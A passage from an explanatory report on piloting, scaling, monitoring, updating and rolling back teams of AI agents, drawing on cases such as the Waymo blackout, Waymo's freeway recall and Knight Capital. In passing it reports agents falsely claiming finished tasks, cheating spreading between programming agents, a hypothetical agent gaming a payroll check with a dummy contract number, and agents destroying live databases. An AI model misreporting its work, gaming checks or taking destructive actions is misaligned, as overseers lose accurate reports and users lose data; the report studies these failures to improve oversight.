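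Opinions differ on two businesses run by AI agents. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a café in Stockholm where an agent had a lease, a budget and full authority over operations. Slashdot reported that by September an AI-managed shop in San Francisco had no customers and was losing money. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing. Two businesses are too few to show how well agents run shops, and publicity affects sales at both.

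### What close supervision hides

Reid and colleagues' warning that frequent intervention may hide coordination faults can be put in numbers. Suppose the onboarding agents make a mistake with a share p of new employees, and the clerk catches a share c of those mistakes. The share that ends in a visible failure is

p(1 − c)

If p is 2% and c is 95%, only 0.1% of new employees are affected, and a pilot with 200 of them has an 82% chance of ending with no visible failures. If the clerk stops checking, the rate rises twentyfold to 2%, even though the agents have not changed.

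It can rise further, because the clerk was also stopping mistakes from spreading. When a clerk corrects Santos's salary in the payroll, nobody finds out whether the agents would also have used the wrong figure to calculate her pension. Similarly, because people stopped Claudius's election, nobody could learn from the pilot whether the other agents would have obeyed the new chief executive. Developers can recover some of this missing information by copying the system's state from just before each intervention into a sandbox and letting the agents carry on without help.

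The catch rate c is also likely to fall. In the psychologist Norman Mackworth's 1940s experiments, people watching a dial for rare jumps of its pointer missed more jumps after the first half hour. Supervising a system that is nearly always right is a similar task. In March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

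CIRCLES also went from two people per car to one, but gave the drivers breaks and had staff monitor the fleet. At the same time, the number of automated cars rose from four to 100, and recruited drivers replaced the controllers' designers. If something had gone badly wrong, it would have been hard to tell which change was responsible.

One way to address these problems is to withdraw supervision in steps. The clerk could approve every payment at first, then a random half, then a random tenth, with the other limits unchanged. If the number of mistakes per employee rises at any step, the company returns to the previous one. The selection should be random because a clerk who chose which entries to check would tend to pick the ones that look odd, and could miss mistakes that look normal, such as the salary for Santos.

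This seems the right approach, but it leaves less data for estimating the error rate. If the clerk checks only 5% of 200 new employees and finds no mistakes, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is still 26%, because the sample is only ten cases. The company could instead let the agents finish the whole job without corrections and check everything in the overnight queue before any money leaves. Coordination faults then have several hours to develop, nobody receives a wrong payment, and 200 cases without a mistake lower the bound to 1.5%. This works only for actions that can be delayed, which excludes tasks like driving.

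### The checkpoint for leaving a pilot

The company should first examine how often people intervened, per employee or per mile, and why. Someone who was not involved should sort the interventions into necessary corrections, precautions and supervisor mistakes, because these mean different things. A falling intervention rate is encouraging only if the supervisors were still paying attention, which the company can test by planting mistakes in the queue. Even a clerk who catches all 20 planted mistakes might miss up to 14% of similar ones, by the same formula as before.

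Near misses should be counted too. If the payroll program blocks a payment because no contract is on file, nobody loses money and no person has to intervene, but the agents still tried to pay someone they shouldn't have. If a guard has to catch such errors every day, it is no longer just a second line of defence, and the evidence that it works has to be correspondingly strong.

Developers should also list the conditions that never came up during the pilot. The learned controllers in the CIRCLES fleet drove on a few November mornings, in three lanes and mainly in one direction. Bad weather kept the main fleet off the road. The onboarding pilot might have had no mass hiring, no payroll outage and no employee who tried to persuade the agents to raise their salary. Developers should either test each missing condition or set a limit to cover it that stays in force after the pilot.

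The last part of the pilot should run with the level of supervision the company intends to keep. If one clerk will look after six offices, one clerk should have that workload during the trial, for full shifts over several weeks. Separate observers can watch and step in only to prevent serious harm, and each intervention counts as a failure. Tests on public roads may need a permit that fixes the number of supervisors, in which case the results apply only to that number. If the agents perform well with an expert at every desk but not with one clerk, the company can keep them at the approval stage, where they may still be useful, and budget for the extra staff.

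## From a small pilot to general use

The onboarding pilot ran at only one office, so it hardly affected the rest of the company. Its agents sent account requests to an IT help desk that serves thirty offices, and the help desk answered quickly because the other offices still worked at human speed. Once all thirty use the agents, each agent's waiting time depends on what the others are doing. In Markov game terms, the other copies of the system have become part of each agent's environment. A successful pilot is good evidence of how a system works when few people use it, but it can be a poor guide to how it works when everyone does.

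### A thousand drivers and a side road

Suppose 1,000 drivers commute to the same town every morning by one of two roads. With x drivers on the main road and y on the side road, the trips take

main road: 20 + x/50 minutes

side road: 25 + y/20 minutes

At first everyone drives on the main road, and the trip takes 40 minutes. A navigation company then tests an agent that sends its users down the side road. Ten drivers try it and arrive in 25.5 minutes. Encouraged by this result, the company gives the agent to all 1,000 drivers, and their trip now takes 75 minutes.

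| Drivers on the side road | Side road (minutes) | Main road (minutes) | Average for all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 (empty) | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 25.5 | 39.8 | 39.7 |
| 100 | 30 | 38 | 37.2 |
| 214 | 35.7 | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| 250 | 37.5 | 35 | 35.6 |
| 500 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 75 | 20 (empty) | 75 |

The pilot correctly measured the value of a side road while it was nearly empty, but the agent's success brings more traffic to that road.

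The two roads take the same time when 20 + (1,000 − y)/50 = 25 + y/20. About 214 drivers then use the side road, every trip takes 35.7 minutes, and no driver can save time by switching. Putting 250 drivers on the side road would shorten the average trip by only about five seconds, and those 250 would travel 2.5 minutes longer than the others. The split that equalizes travel times seems the better choice here.

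A cooperative system would first have to coordinate how many drivers take each road. If every agent checks yesterday's times and picks the faster road, all 1,000 take the side road on Tuesday and need 75 minutes, then all return to the main road on Wednesday, and they keep alternating. Each agent follows a sensible rule with accurate information, but the rule fails when all of them follow it at once. If each agent instead picked the side road at random with a probability of 21.4%, between about 190 and 240 drivers would use it on most days, and the agents would not need to communicate.

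That probability is right only for 1,000 drivers. On a holiday with 500, the two roads take equally long when 71 drivers, or about 14%, use the side road. The agents therefore need a common estimate of demand. They also need to know about other companies' agents. If two companies share the drivers equally and each sends 214 down the side road, those 428 drivers take 46.4 minutes, while drivers on the main road take 31.4. And if the companies aim for the lowest average travel time, someone has to decide who takes the slower road, perhaps by having drivers take turns.

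### Why users and non-users are a poor comparison

The usual way to test a new product is to give it to a random half of the users and compare them with the other half. This works if the product doesn't affect the other half. In the road example it does, because every driver who leaves the main road makes it faster for those who stay. Statisticians call it interference when one participant's treatment affects another participant's outcome.

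If the agent redirects a share p of the drivers, the difference between users and non-users is

(25 + 50p) − (40 − 20p) = 70p − 15 minutes

The company instead needs to know the effect of giving the agent to everyone compared with giving it to no one, which is 75 − 40, or 35 minutes longer. With 1% of drivers using the agent, the comparison shows users arriving 14.3 minutes sooner than non-users. With half of them using it, users arrive 20 minutes later, which is the right direction but much too small. With 214 users, the comparison shows no difference, although everyone arrives 4.3 minutes sooner than before the agent existed. Repeating the test in a hundred identical towns would give the same wrong answers with smaller margins of error.

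The bias can be just as serious in real marketplaces. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) cites earlier work in which the bias was as large as the effect the experiment was meant to measure. Customers compete for the same goods, so if a better search page helps one group book the best rooms, the other group can no longer book them. The comparison then counts both the first group's gain and the second group's loss. Once everyone has the new page, that loss disappears, and the gain may disappear too.

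Holtz (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, measured this bias at the home-rental company Airbnb by comparing two experimental designs. One randomly assigned a treatment to each listing separately. The other grouped similar listings, which compete for the same guests, and randomly assigned a treatment to each group. The two designs produced clearly different estimates, and 32.6% of the listing-by-listing estimate was due to interference rather than a real effect of the treatment. The true bias may be larger, since guests can also switch between groups. Holtz also found weak evidence that the bias depends on whether rooms or guests are in short supply, so a company can't assume that the same percentage applies everywhere.

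The onboarding pilot could also mislead in this way. The agents file their account requests at exactly nine, ahead of every human manager, so new employees at the pilot office get their accounts early and those at other offices get theirs late. Once all thirty offices use agents, no office can get ahead of the others this way.

### Randomising regions or periods

The remedy is to randomise something large enough to contain the interference. A company can assign whole regions to the old or new system at random, or it can switch one whole region between the two at random times, which is called a switchback experiment. According to *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024), farm researchers used this design long before online marketplaces did. In the commuter town, the navigation company could redirect everyone one morning and nobody the next, and it would know within two days that something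 was badly wrong. It could learn more, and annoy fewer people, by randomly redirecting none, 10%, 20% or 30% of drivers each morning.

*Driver Positioning and Incentive Budgeting with an Escrow Mechanism for Ridesharing Platforms* (2021) describes how Lyft used such a design to decide whether to launch a system in all its markets. The system offers drivers money to move to places where riders will need them. When a driver accepts, nearby drivers face more competition and riders find a car sooner. Estimates that ignore these effects can be wrong by a factor of ten, so a real 1% gain in completed rides might look like 10%. Lyft therefore randomly chose one version for everyone in a market to use during each time interval, then combined the local results into an estimate for the whole platform. Some interference remained because drivers chase high prices, but in Lyft's validation experiments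 it was small compared with the bias the design removed.

Better protection against bias reduces precision. Two weeks of morning commutes in the example produce 14,000 trips but only 14 mornings to compare, much as 3,000 agent records can come from only 100 team runs. Switching more often gives more periods, but effects carry over from one period to the next. If a ride-hailing market takes an hour to settle after each switch, a company that switches every two hours can trust only half of its data. Switching once a day spoils only about 4% of the data but leaves 14 periods in two weeks instead of 168. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* recommends switching less often when carryover is the larger source of error.

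*Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that treats a whole city as one unit when testing new fares. For other systems, the right unit is whatever the agents share. Picking 15 of the 30 offices at random would not remove the interference between them, since they all use the same help desk. The company that runs them would have to switch all the offices together, probably monthly, because onboarding one person takes days and a daily switch would put the same employee under both systems. A switchback experiment would be easier on Interstate 24, where alternating the two speed-limit controllers weekly would cause little carryover.

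### When agents fail together

More agents also mean more failures, and it matters a great deal whether they are independent. If 1,000 agents each fail independently on one day in 1,000, the average is one failure a day. A fault in something they all share could produce the same average by stopping every agent on one day in 1,000 and none on the other 999.

| With 1,000 agents | Independent faults | One shared fault |
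|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no failure | 37% | 99.9% |
| Days with more than 5 failures | About 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Likely worst day in ten years | About 6 failures | 1,000 failures |

Two people could look after the agents in the first column. If the same two people looked after the agents in the second column, they would have nothing to do for years and then have to deal with a thousand stopped agents in one morning.

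A small pilot tends to make the more dangerous system look safer. With ten agents running for 90 days, the chance of seeing no failure is about 41% if faults are independent and 91% if they are all shared. Even if a shared fault appeared, it would stop only ten agents, and the supervisors would restart them within a few hours.

Agents can share a model, a server, a map, a mobile network or a person who answers their questions. A shared model can cause the monoculture collapse that Reid and colleagues describe, and a shared server affected every car in the CIRCLES trial. Failures can also start in one agent and spread, as cheating did among the programming agents.

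### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

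Stopping to ask for help is safe for one car on a quiet street but dangerous when many cars do it at once, and the number of remote staff needed depends on how often that happens. Waymo has declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and ten remote staff, who together can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car asks once an hour, which makes about 13 requests a minute, and nobody waits long. In a blackout, each moving car asks every 20 minutes, which makes 40 requests a minute at first. The queue grows until 400 cars are standing still and the 400 still moving send only 20 requests a minute. Each stopped car then waits 20 minutes. A pilot with 50 cars and two staff would get through the same blackout without a queue.

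In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help, an average of nearly two per car. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that it can't always tell whether a car needed the help it got. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports 63 manual retrievals, which agrees with Waymo's percentage. It also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure apparently counts stops rather than cars.

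The city's records include details that Waymo's totals leave out. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city found at least four such incidents. The city thinks its count is too low because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports.

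Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., nearly an hour after requests had begun to pile up. This did not move the cars that were already stuck, and the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times to get cars moved and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. At the hearing that SFCTA describes, Waymo blamed the surge in requests for the slow hotline as well, so the hotline for clearing stuck cars had failed at the same time as the channel that was supposed to keep cars from getting stuck.

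There had been a warning in June 2025, when city dispatchers made five calls to the hotline during an emergency, lasting 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response. The city does not mention a blocked ambulance on that occasion, and it would have been easy to treat the calls as a minor nuisance.

Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the agency's new rules to address, but the city wants emergency plans that grow with the fleet. The city concedes that it can't separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the blackout, but the delayed ambulance and the hours on hold are enough to support its request. Missy Cummings of George Mason University also sees a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote help, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*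 (2025).

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark a whole area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes should help in the next blackout but may do little in an earthquake, when cars would need help with other problems. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, so it is unclear how much the network outage contributed. Adding remote staff would not help a car that can't reach them, so the car needs a safe action it can take without a reply, such as pulling out of the traffic lane before it stops.

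### Construction zones on the freeway

Waymo's cars had driven on California freeways for years before the company offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The problems that followed came from the software in every car, with no overloaded staff involved:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into closed construction zones in Phoenix, past ramp-closure signs | Freeway limits until Waymo had improved its handling of closures |
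| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Freeway limits, then a recall and new software |
| 25 June | | Freeway driving began to resume |
| 5 November | Three cars entered a closure on Route 101 | |
| 6 November | One car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 | |
| 11 November | | California barred driverless freeway operation |

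The first three rows come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US vehicle-safety regulator. The recall covered all 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway driving, and an estimated 100% of them had the defect. The cars either failed to recognise a construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding some other hazard.

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* quotes Waymo as calling the November episodes "largely isolated incidents". The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) sees "recurring incursions" and an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo's own recall report supports the DMV. Its table lists 16 entries into construction zones, all on just four days. Several cars making the same mistake on the same day is what one would expect if a particular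 kind of road layout triggers a fault they share, since independent mistakes would have been spread over more days.

Waymo is right that the cars on Route 101 injured nobody and hit nothing. But construction workers were nearby, so the cars' entries into the construction zones were near misses. Neither these entries nor the blackout would have shown up much in Waymo's crash comparison. To calculate a failure rate, an outsider would also need to know how many construction zones the cars had handled correctly.

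The DMV's authority ends at the state border, but Waymo was running the same software elsewhere. Waymo told Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, that it had paused freeway driving in all its markets to "evaluate our performance". *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. This was the right response to a shared fault, since a clean record in Miami may only mean that the cars there had not yet met the kind of lane closure that triggers it. KQED reports that the DMV's order also covers tests on California freeways, whereas Waymo told Paoletto that it would continue them with a trained specialist in the car. The DMV's finding is about driverless operation, so tests with a specialist are probably still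 allowed.

The dates also show how hard it is to know that a fix has worked. Waymo's April measures dealt with closures and ramp signs in Phoenix, and a month later cars drove between cones in California. After the June restart, 133 days passed before the November entries that the DMV cites, so a company that waited three months before expanding would still have expanded too early. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 300 days without such an entry to show that days with such entries come less than once in 100. Adding cars shortens the wait only if they meet new construction sites, because a hundred cars passing the same cones provide little more evidence than one.

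### The checkpoint for general use

The company should expand in steps, for example from one office to three, ten and then thirty, and predict the results of each step before taking it. In the road example, users saved 14.3 minutes when there were ten users and 8 minutes when there were 100. A straight line through those two points reaches zero at 214 users, so the navigation company could have predicted the problem while nine-tenths of the drivers were still on the main road. As in the pilot, each step should change only one thing.

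Trends from earlier stages can't predict a limit that takes effect suddenly. In the hypothetical blackout, no lasting queue forms with 400 cars, but each car beyond that number adds one to the cars standing still. Expanding from 100 cars to 200 and then 400 would have shown no sign of the limit. Only a load test can find such a limit before it is reached in real use, and the test has to include people. The onboarding company could have all thirty offices hire at once in the sandbox while the payroll program is down, and send the resulting questions to the clerks who will answer them in general use. It should raise the load until something fails, so that it knows how much spare capacity it has.

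Robotaxi tests can use two limits from California's April 2026 rules as pass marks. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires companies to respond to calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. Testers should issue the order when the remote staff are already as busy as they were on the evening of the blackout, because meeting the limits when staff are not busy shows little.

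The pause between steps has to be long enough for the slowest effect that matters to appear. If an agent enters the wrong salary for Maria Santos, she may not notice until payday, so a two-week pause could end before anyone has been paid. A mistake in her tax record might stay hidden until the end of the year. The company can't wait a year at every step, but it can check a sample of tax records by hand and keep doing so as it expands the deployment. People also need time to change their behaviour. Commuters who hear about a fast side road may take weeks to try it.

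Finally, the company should list everything the agents share and work out how many would stop if it failed. Let f be the largest share of agents that depend on any one thing, and R the number of stopped agents that staff can take over at once. The number of agents, N, should then satisfy

f · N ≤ R

If staff can take over from 40 agents at once and all the agents use one server, the company should run no more than 40 agents. With five separate servers, each serving a fifth of the agents, the limit rises to 200. But if all the agents call the same language model, a failure of that model could stop every agent, so the limit is still 40.

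Running several models would lower f, but the company would need new cross-play tests before it could rely on the mixture. It would be simpler to let the agents stop safely without anyone's help. If the finance agent can leave an unfinished payment in the overnight queue with a note for the clerk, no one has to take over at once when it stops, and R can be much larger. The load test should confirm that the clerks can clear the queue before the payments are due.

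## Monitoring, updates and rollback

Evidence from a pilot goes out of date. Once the onboarding agents run in all thirty offices, the company will reword their prompts, suppliers will replace the underlying models, and tax rules will change. The company has to notice when results get worse, find out why, and be able to stop the agents or return to an earlier version.

### What to watch in a group

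Ordinary software monitoring tracks whether a program is running, how fast it answers and how often it reports an error. Microsoft's *Implement progressive deployment strategies*, a guide for engineers, warns that a new prompt or model can produce very different answers while these numbers stay the same. Grading each agent's answers helps, but some faults appear only in what passes between the agents:

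| Group fault | What to measure | How each agent may look alone |
|---|---|---|
| Message loops | Messages per finished job | Prompt replies |
| Agreement without checking | Share of approvals where the checker opened the contract | Nearly every check passes |
| Queues | Age of the oldest unanswered request | Normal time per request |
| Guard interventions | Blocked actions per job | Jobs finish normally |
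| New dependencies | Whose output each agent reads before it acts | Correct answers |

Loops can start from a small change. If each message prompts m further messages on average, one request leads to a total of

1 + m + m² + … = 1 / (1 − m)

messages, provided that m is below 1. That is 2 messages when m is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. At 1 or above, the expected total has no limit. A prompt that makes agents confirm receipt a little more often could therefore swamp the team.

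Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that early agents distracted one another with too many updates and sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. Anthropic now monitors patterns in its agents' decisions and interactions without reading users' conversations, which helps protect their privacy.

The age of the oldest unanswered request is a better warning than the average response time, which leaves out unanswered requests. A drop in guard interventions also needs an explanation. If the payroll program stops blocking payments, the agents may have improved, but someone may also have switched the guard off, or an agent may have discovered that the program accepts eight zeros as a contract number.

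Dependencies between agents can change even when no agent is updated. For example, the IT agent might start taking start dates from the finance agent because the finance agent answers faster than the HR agent. A fault in the finance agent would then delay new employees' IT accounts as well as their pay, and the company's list of what the agents share would be wrong.

Monitoring should rely on system records rather than the agents' reports. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, files and persistent memory. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the system's state showed otherwise. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. The study describes eleven selected cases, so it doesn't establish how common these faults are.

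### Changes in the environment and changes in the agents

Suppose the share of wrong salaries rises from 1% in March to 4% in September. If the company saved March's agents and March's cases, including the records and tool versions of that time, it can run each set of agents on the other month's cases in a sandbox:

| March's agents on September's cases | September's agents on March's cases | Probable cause |
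|---|---|---|
| 4% wrong | 1% wrong | The cases changed, perhaps through a new contract form |
| 1% wrong | 4% wrong | The agents changed |
| 4% wrong | 4% wrong | Both changed, and either change is enough to cause errors |
| 1% wrong | 1% wrong | The new agents can't handle something new in the cases |

Testers should test the whole team first, because each agent's environment includes the others. If the agents have changed, restoring an earlier version of one agent at a time can show which one is responsible. The agents may have changed even if the company updated nothing, since they can accumulate notes in memory and a supplier can alter a model it hosts.

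Comparing the new version with the old one requires many cases. Huo and colleagues note that an agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time, even if the system hasn't changed. With 100 cases, error rates of 1% and 4% amount to one error and four errors, a difference that could easily be chance. With 1,000 cases, the same rates amount to 10 and 40 errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The company also needs to be able to run the old version, which may not be possible if a supplier has withdrawn the model.

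### How updates make old evidence obsolete

A test result applies only to the configuration that was tested. Changing the model can change the agents' private conventions, as the lamp game showed. In Vaid's experiments, adding one sentence to the prompt made cheating several times more common. Anthropic found that small changes to the lead agent can unpredictably change how its subagents behave, so unchanged agents may also need new tests.

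Changing a tool's version can reverse the effect of an agent's request. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, studied a program that lets agents use the code-hosting site GitHub. A request that gives only a name creates a private project in version 1.4 but a public one in version 1.3. An agent that has read version 1.4's description can therefore correctly leave out the privacy setting when creating a private project. If engineers roll back to version 1.3 while the request is waiting for approval, the project will be created as public.

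Kim and Kang tested rollbacks on a server cluster, with a recorder in place of GitHub. Every request they held back during a rollback came out as public, although neither the agent nor the person approving it had made a mistake. Stating the privacy setting explicitly prevented the error. Comparing tool descriptions would not always reveal this kind of change in a tool's behavior. For example, one version of a database tool altered data in read-only mode and a later version refused to, but the tool's description did not show the change.

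Companies may make such changes too often to examine each one. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) reports that coding agents trigger more than half of the roughly six million daily deployments on the hosting platform Vercel, up from under 3% six months earlier, though many of these are only previews. It also cites data from 22,000 developers in which the number of unreviewed changes rose by 31.3%, and argues that configuration, data and automation set off the past year's worst outages. A review that covers only new code would miss those triggers.

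### Sixteen versions of one team

The onboarding team has four roles: HR, IT, finance and the checker. If each agent can be the old or new version, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible teams. Testing the all-old and all-new teams covers two of them.

The other fourteen can fail even if both of those work perfectly. Suppose the old HR agent records what Maria Santos actually earns, $36,000 a year, and the old finance agent divides it by twelve. The new HR agent records the full-time salary of $60,000 and adds her 60% working share in a separate field. The new finance agent multiplies the salary by the share, which it takes from the contract if the field is missing. Her monthly pay is then:

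| | Old finance agent | New finance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Old HR agent | $3,000 | $1,800 |
| New HR agent | $5,000 | $3,000 |

Microsoft's *Design multi-agent deployment pipelines* recommends checking, before any update, that each agent can still read what the others produce. It also recommends updating an agent before the agents that depend on it. Both are good advice, but the suggested check compares field names and types and treats a new optional field as safe. Because the working share is a new optional field, the check would pass, the company would update the HR agent first, and Santos would get $5,000.

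The company can test all sixteen teams by planting cases like hers, where old and new agents interpret a record differently. With ten roles there would be 1,024 teams, so testers would have to choose a subset. For four roles, five teams cover every combination of versions for every pair of agents: the all-old team and the four teams with exactly one old agent. The company should also test the all-new team, since that is the one it wants to keep. Some faults appear only with a particular combination of three agents, and these six teams could miss them.

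The company can also reduce the number of teams it has to test by updating the agents one at a time in a fixed order. With four agents, only five teams then occur, three of which mix old and new versions. But the company must undo the updates in reverse order, or it will create teams that it never tested.

### Gradual replacement or a single switch

For a canary release, Microsoft suggests sending 5% of requests to the new version, watching the results for 24 hours, and then moving to 25%, 50% and 100% over several days. If there are many copies of each agent and each step of a job goes to a random copy, a canary release mostly tests mixed teams:

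| Share of new copies in each role | Jobs with an all-old team | Jobs with a mixed team | Jobs with an all-new team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0.0006% |
| 25% | 31.6% | 68.0% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6.25% | 87.5% | 6.25% |

At 5%, about six jobs in a million would go to the team the company is trying to evaluate, and nearly one in five would go to a team it never intended to have.

Switching the whole team at once avoids this. Tudor Dumitraș describes an upgrade system, Imago, in which users can reach either the complete old version or the complete new one, but never both. Microsoft's equivalent keeps two full sets of equipment and can switch back in seconds, whereas a canary release takes hours. It costs twice as much during the change, and a fault in the new version reaches everyone immediately.

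It is probably best to assign each onboarding job to a single team of agents. An all-new team would handle 5% of new employees from the first form to the first payment, and the old team would handle the rest. Anthropic does something similar with its research agents, which may be anywhere in a long task when an update arrives. It keeps both versions running and gradually moves traffic to the new one. The two onboarding teams would still share the help desk and the employee records, so those need separate tests. Highway speed signs can't be divided into separate jobs because each sign's limit depends on the next, so all the signs in one direction would have to switch together.

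A request waiting for approval should keep the version it was written for. When an agent makes a request, Kim and Kang's system records which later version may also carry it out. In a test with six waiting requests, the system completed the three that would stay private and blocked the three that would have become public. Requiring the original version blocked all six, which is safe but leaves more work for people.

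### Knight Capital's eighth server

In 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of its eight servers had missed an update. No AI was involved. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the incident in detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's servers split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. They still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and never retested the function. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the order marker that had once switched Power Peg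 on.

Knight began copying the new code to the servers in stages on 27 July. A technician missed the eighth server and nobody checked. The gradual rollout did not reveal the mistake, because the marked orders that needed the new code did not arrive until the programme opened. Seven servers then handled them correctly, but on the eighth the marker started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked. Knight made 4 million trades in 45 minutes from 212 customer orders.

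From about 8 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them before trading opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a very large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders.

The attempted rollback made things worse because staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers while marked orders were still coming in. The old code started Power Peg when it received those orders, so all eight servers now had the fault. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

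A simple precaution would have been to accept no marked orders until all eight servers reported the new version. Elastic, which makes search software, applies this principle during gradual upgrades. New functions stay off or run in a compatible mode until no machine in the group runs the old version.

### Recent failures of AI agents

The best-known incidents of 2026 involved single agents with too much access. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the coding agent Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds in April. A person watching a monitor could not have reacted in time. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database in July after mistaking it for a test one. The agent admitted its mistake, but backups restored only part of the data. Tom's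 Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a similar loss of months of work, though the outlet treats the account as unconfirmed.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The count suggests that these were not freak events, but it doesn't give a failure rate without the number of agents running. Cyera also sells data-security products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

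Monitoring helped little in these cases because the damage was complete before anyone could respond. A delay before deletions, like the overnight queue for payments, would give people time to act. Backups help if the agents have no permission to change them and someone has recently restored one successfully. The other agents also have to stop any work that depends on the missing or half-restored data, or they may fill the gaps with guesses.

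### What rollback cannot undo

Microsoft's *Automate rollback procedures* suggests returning to the previous version automatically when errors exceed twice their normal rate or when quality scores fall by more than 5%. It expects a response to the rise in errors within five minutes and to the drop in quality within four to six hours. Santos's wrong salary produces no error message, so only the quality score could reveal it. At 20 payments an hour, the finance agent would make 80 to 120 more payments in those four to six hours.

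In the Markov game, rollback restores the old policies π but leaves the environment in its current state s, which the old agents might never have produced. Suppose the company restores the old team after using the new one for a month. The new HR agent's records still have full-time salaries in the salary field, so the old finance agent reads $60,000 for Santos and pays her $5,000. Neither team would have made this mistake by itself. Engineers would have to convert the records back before restarting the old agents.

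Some effects lie outside the company's systems, so restoring the old agents doesn't undo them. The company can't unsend a message to a supplier, and it can recover an overpayment only through a second transaction, when Santos may already have spent the money. Managers who have learned that the new agents accept corrections by email will keep sending them after the old agents return. Agents with memory may also keep acting on notes from the abandoned version.

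Software upgrades were failing before AI agents existed. In *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied 123 upgrade failures in eight systems. Such failures are so disruptive partly because their damage can persist after a simple rollback. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that received six rounds of upgrades. Rollback succeeded in 79.8% of the cases where the robot's behaviour had drifted after an upgrade. About a fifth of the attempts failed even with one robot and no people to adapt to it, so a company should not assume that rollback will work for a team of agents.

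Microsoft advises rolling back any dependent agents that changed in the same release, so that agents from different releases don't run together. However, its sample script activates the first inactive version in a list, which may not belong to a team the company has tested. It is safer to save the last tested team as a single unit, with its models, prompts, tools and record formats. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, recommends deliberately triggering a rollback during testing. For the onboarding agents, that test should start with several jobs half finished and new-format records already in the system.

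### Stopping the team

Stopping is usually more urgent than rolling back, since it limits the damage while people work out what went wrong. Suppose a clerk notices at 2 p.m. that the finance agent is overpaying part-time staff. An orderly stop has five steps:

1. **Halt new actions.** The payroll and account programs refuse new commands from the agents, and new hiring requests wait in a queue. The programs should enforce this, because an agent in the middle of a long task may not read an instruction to stop.
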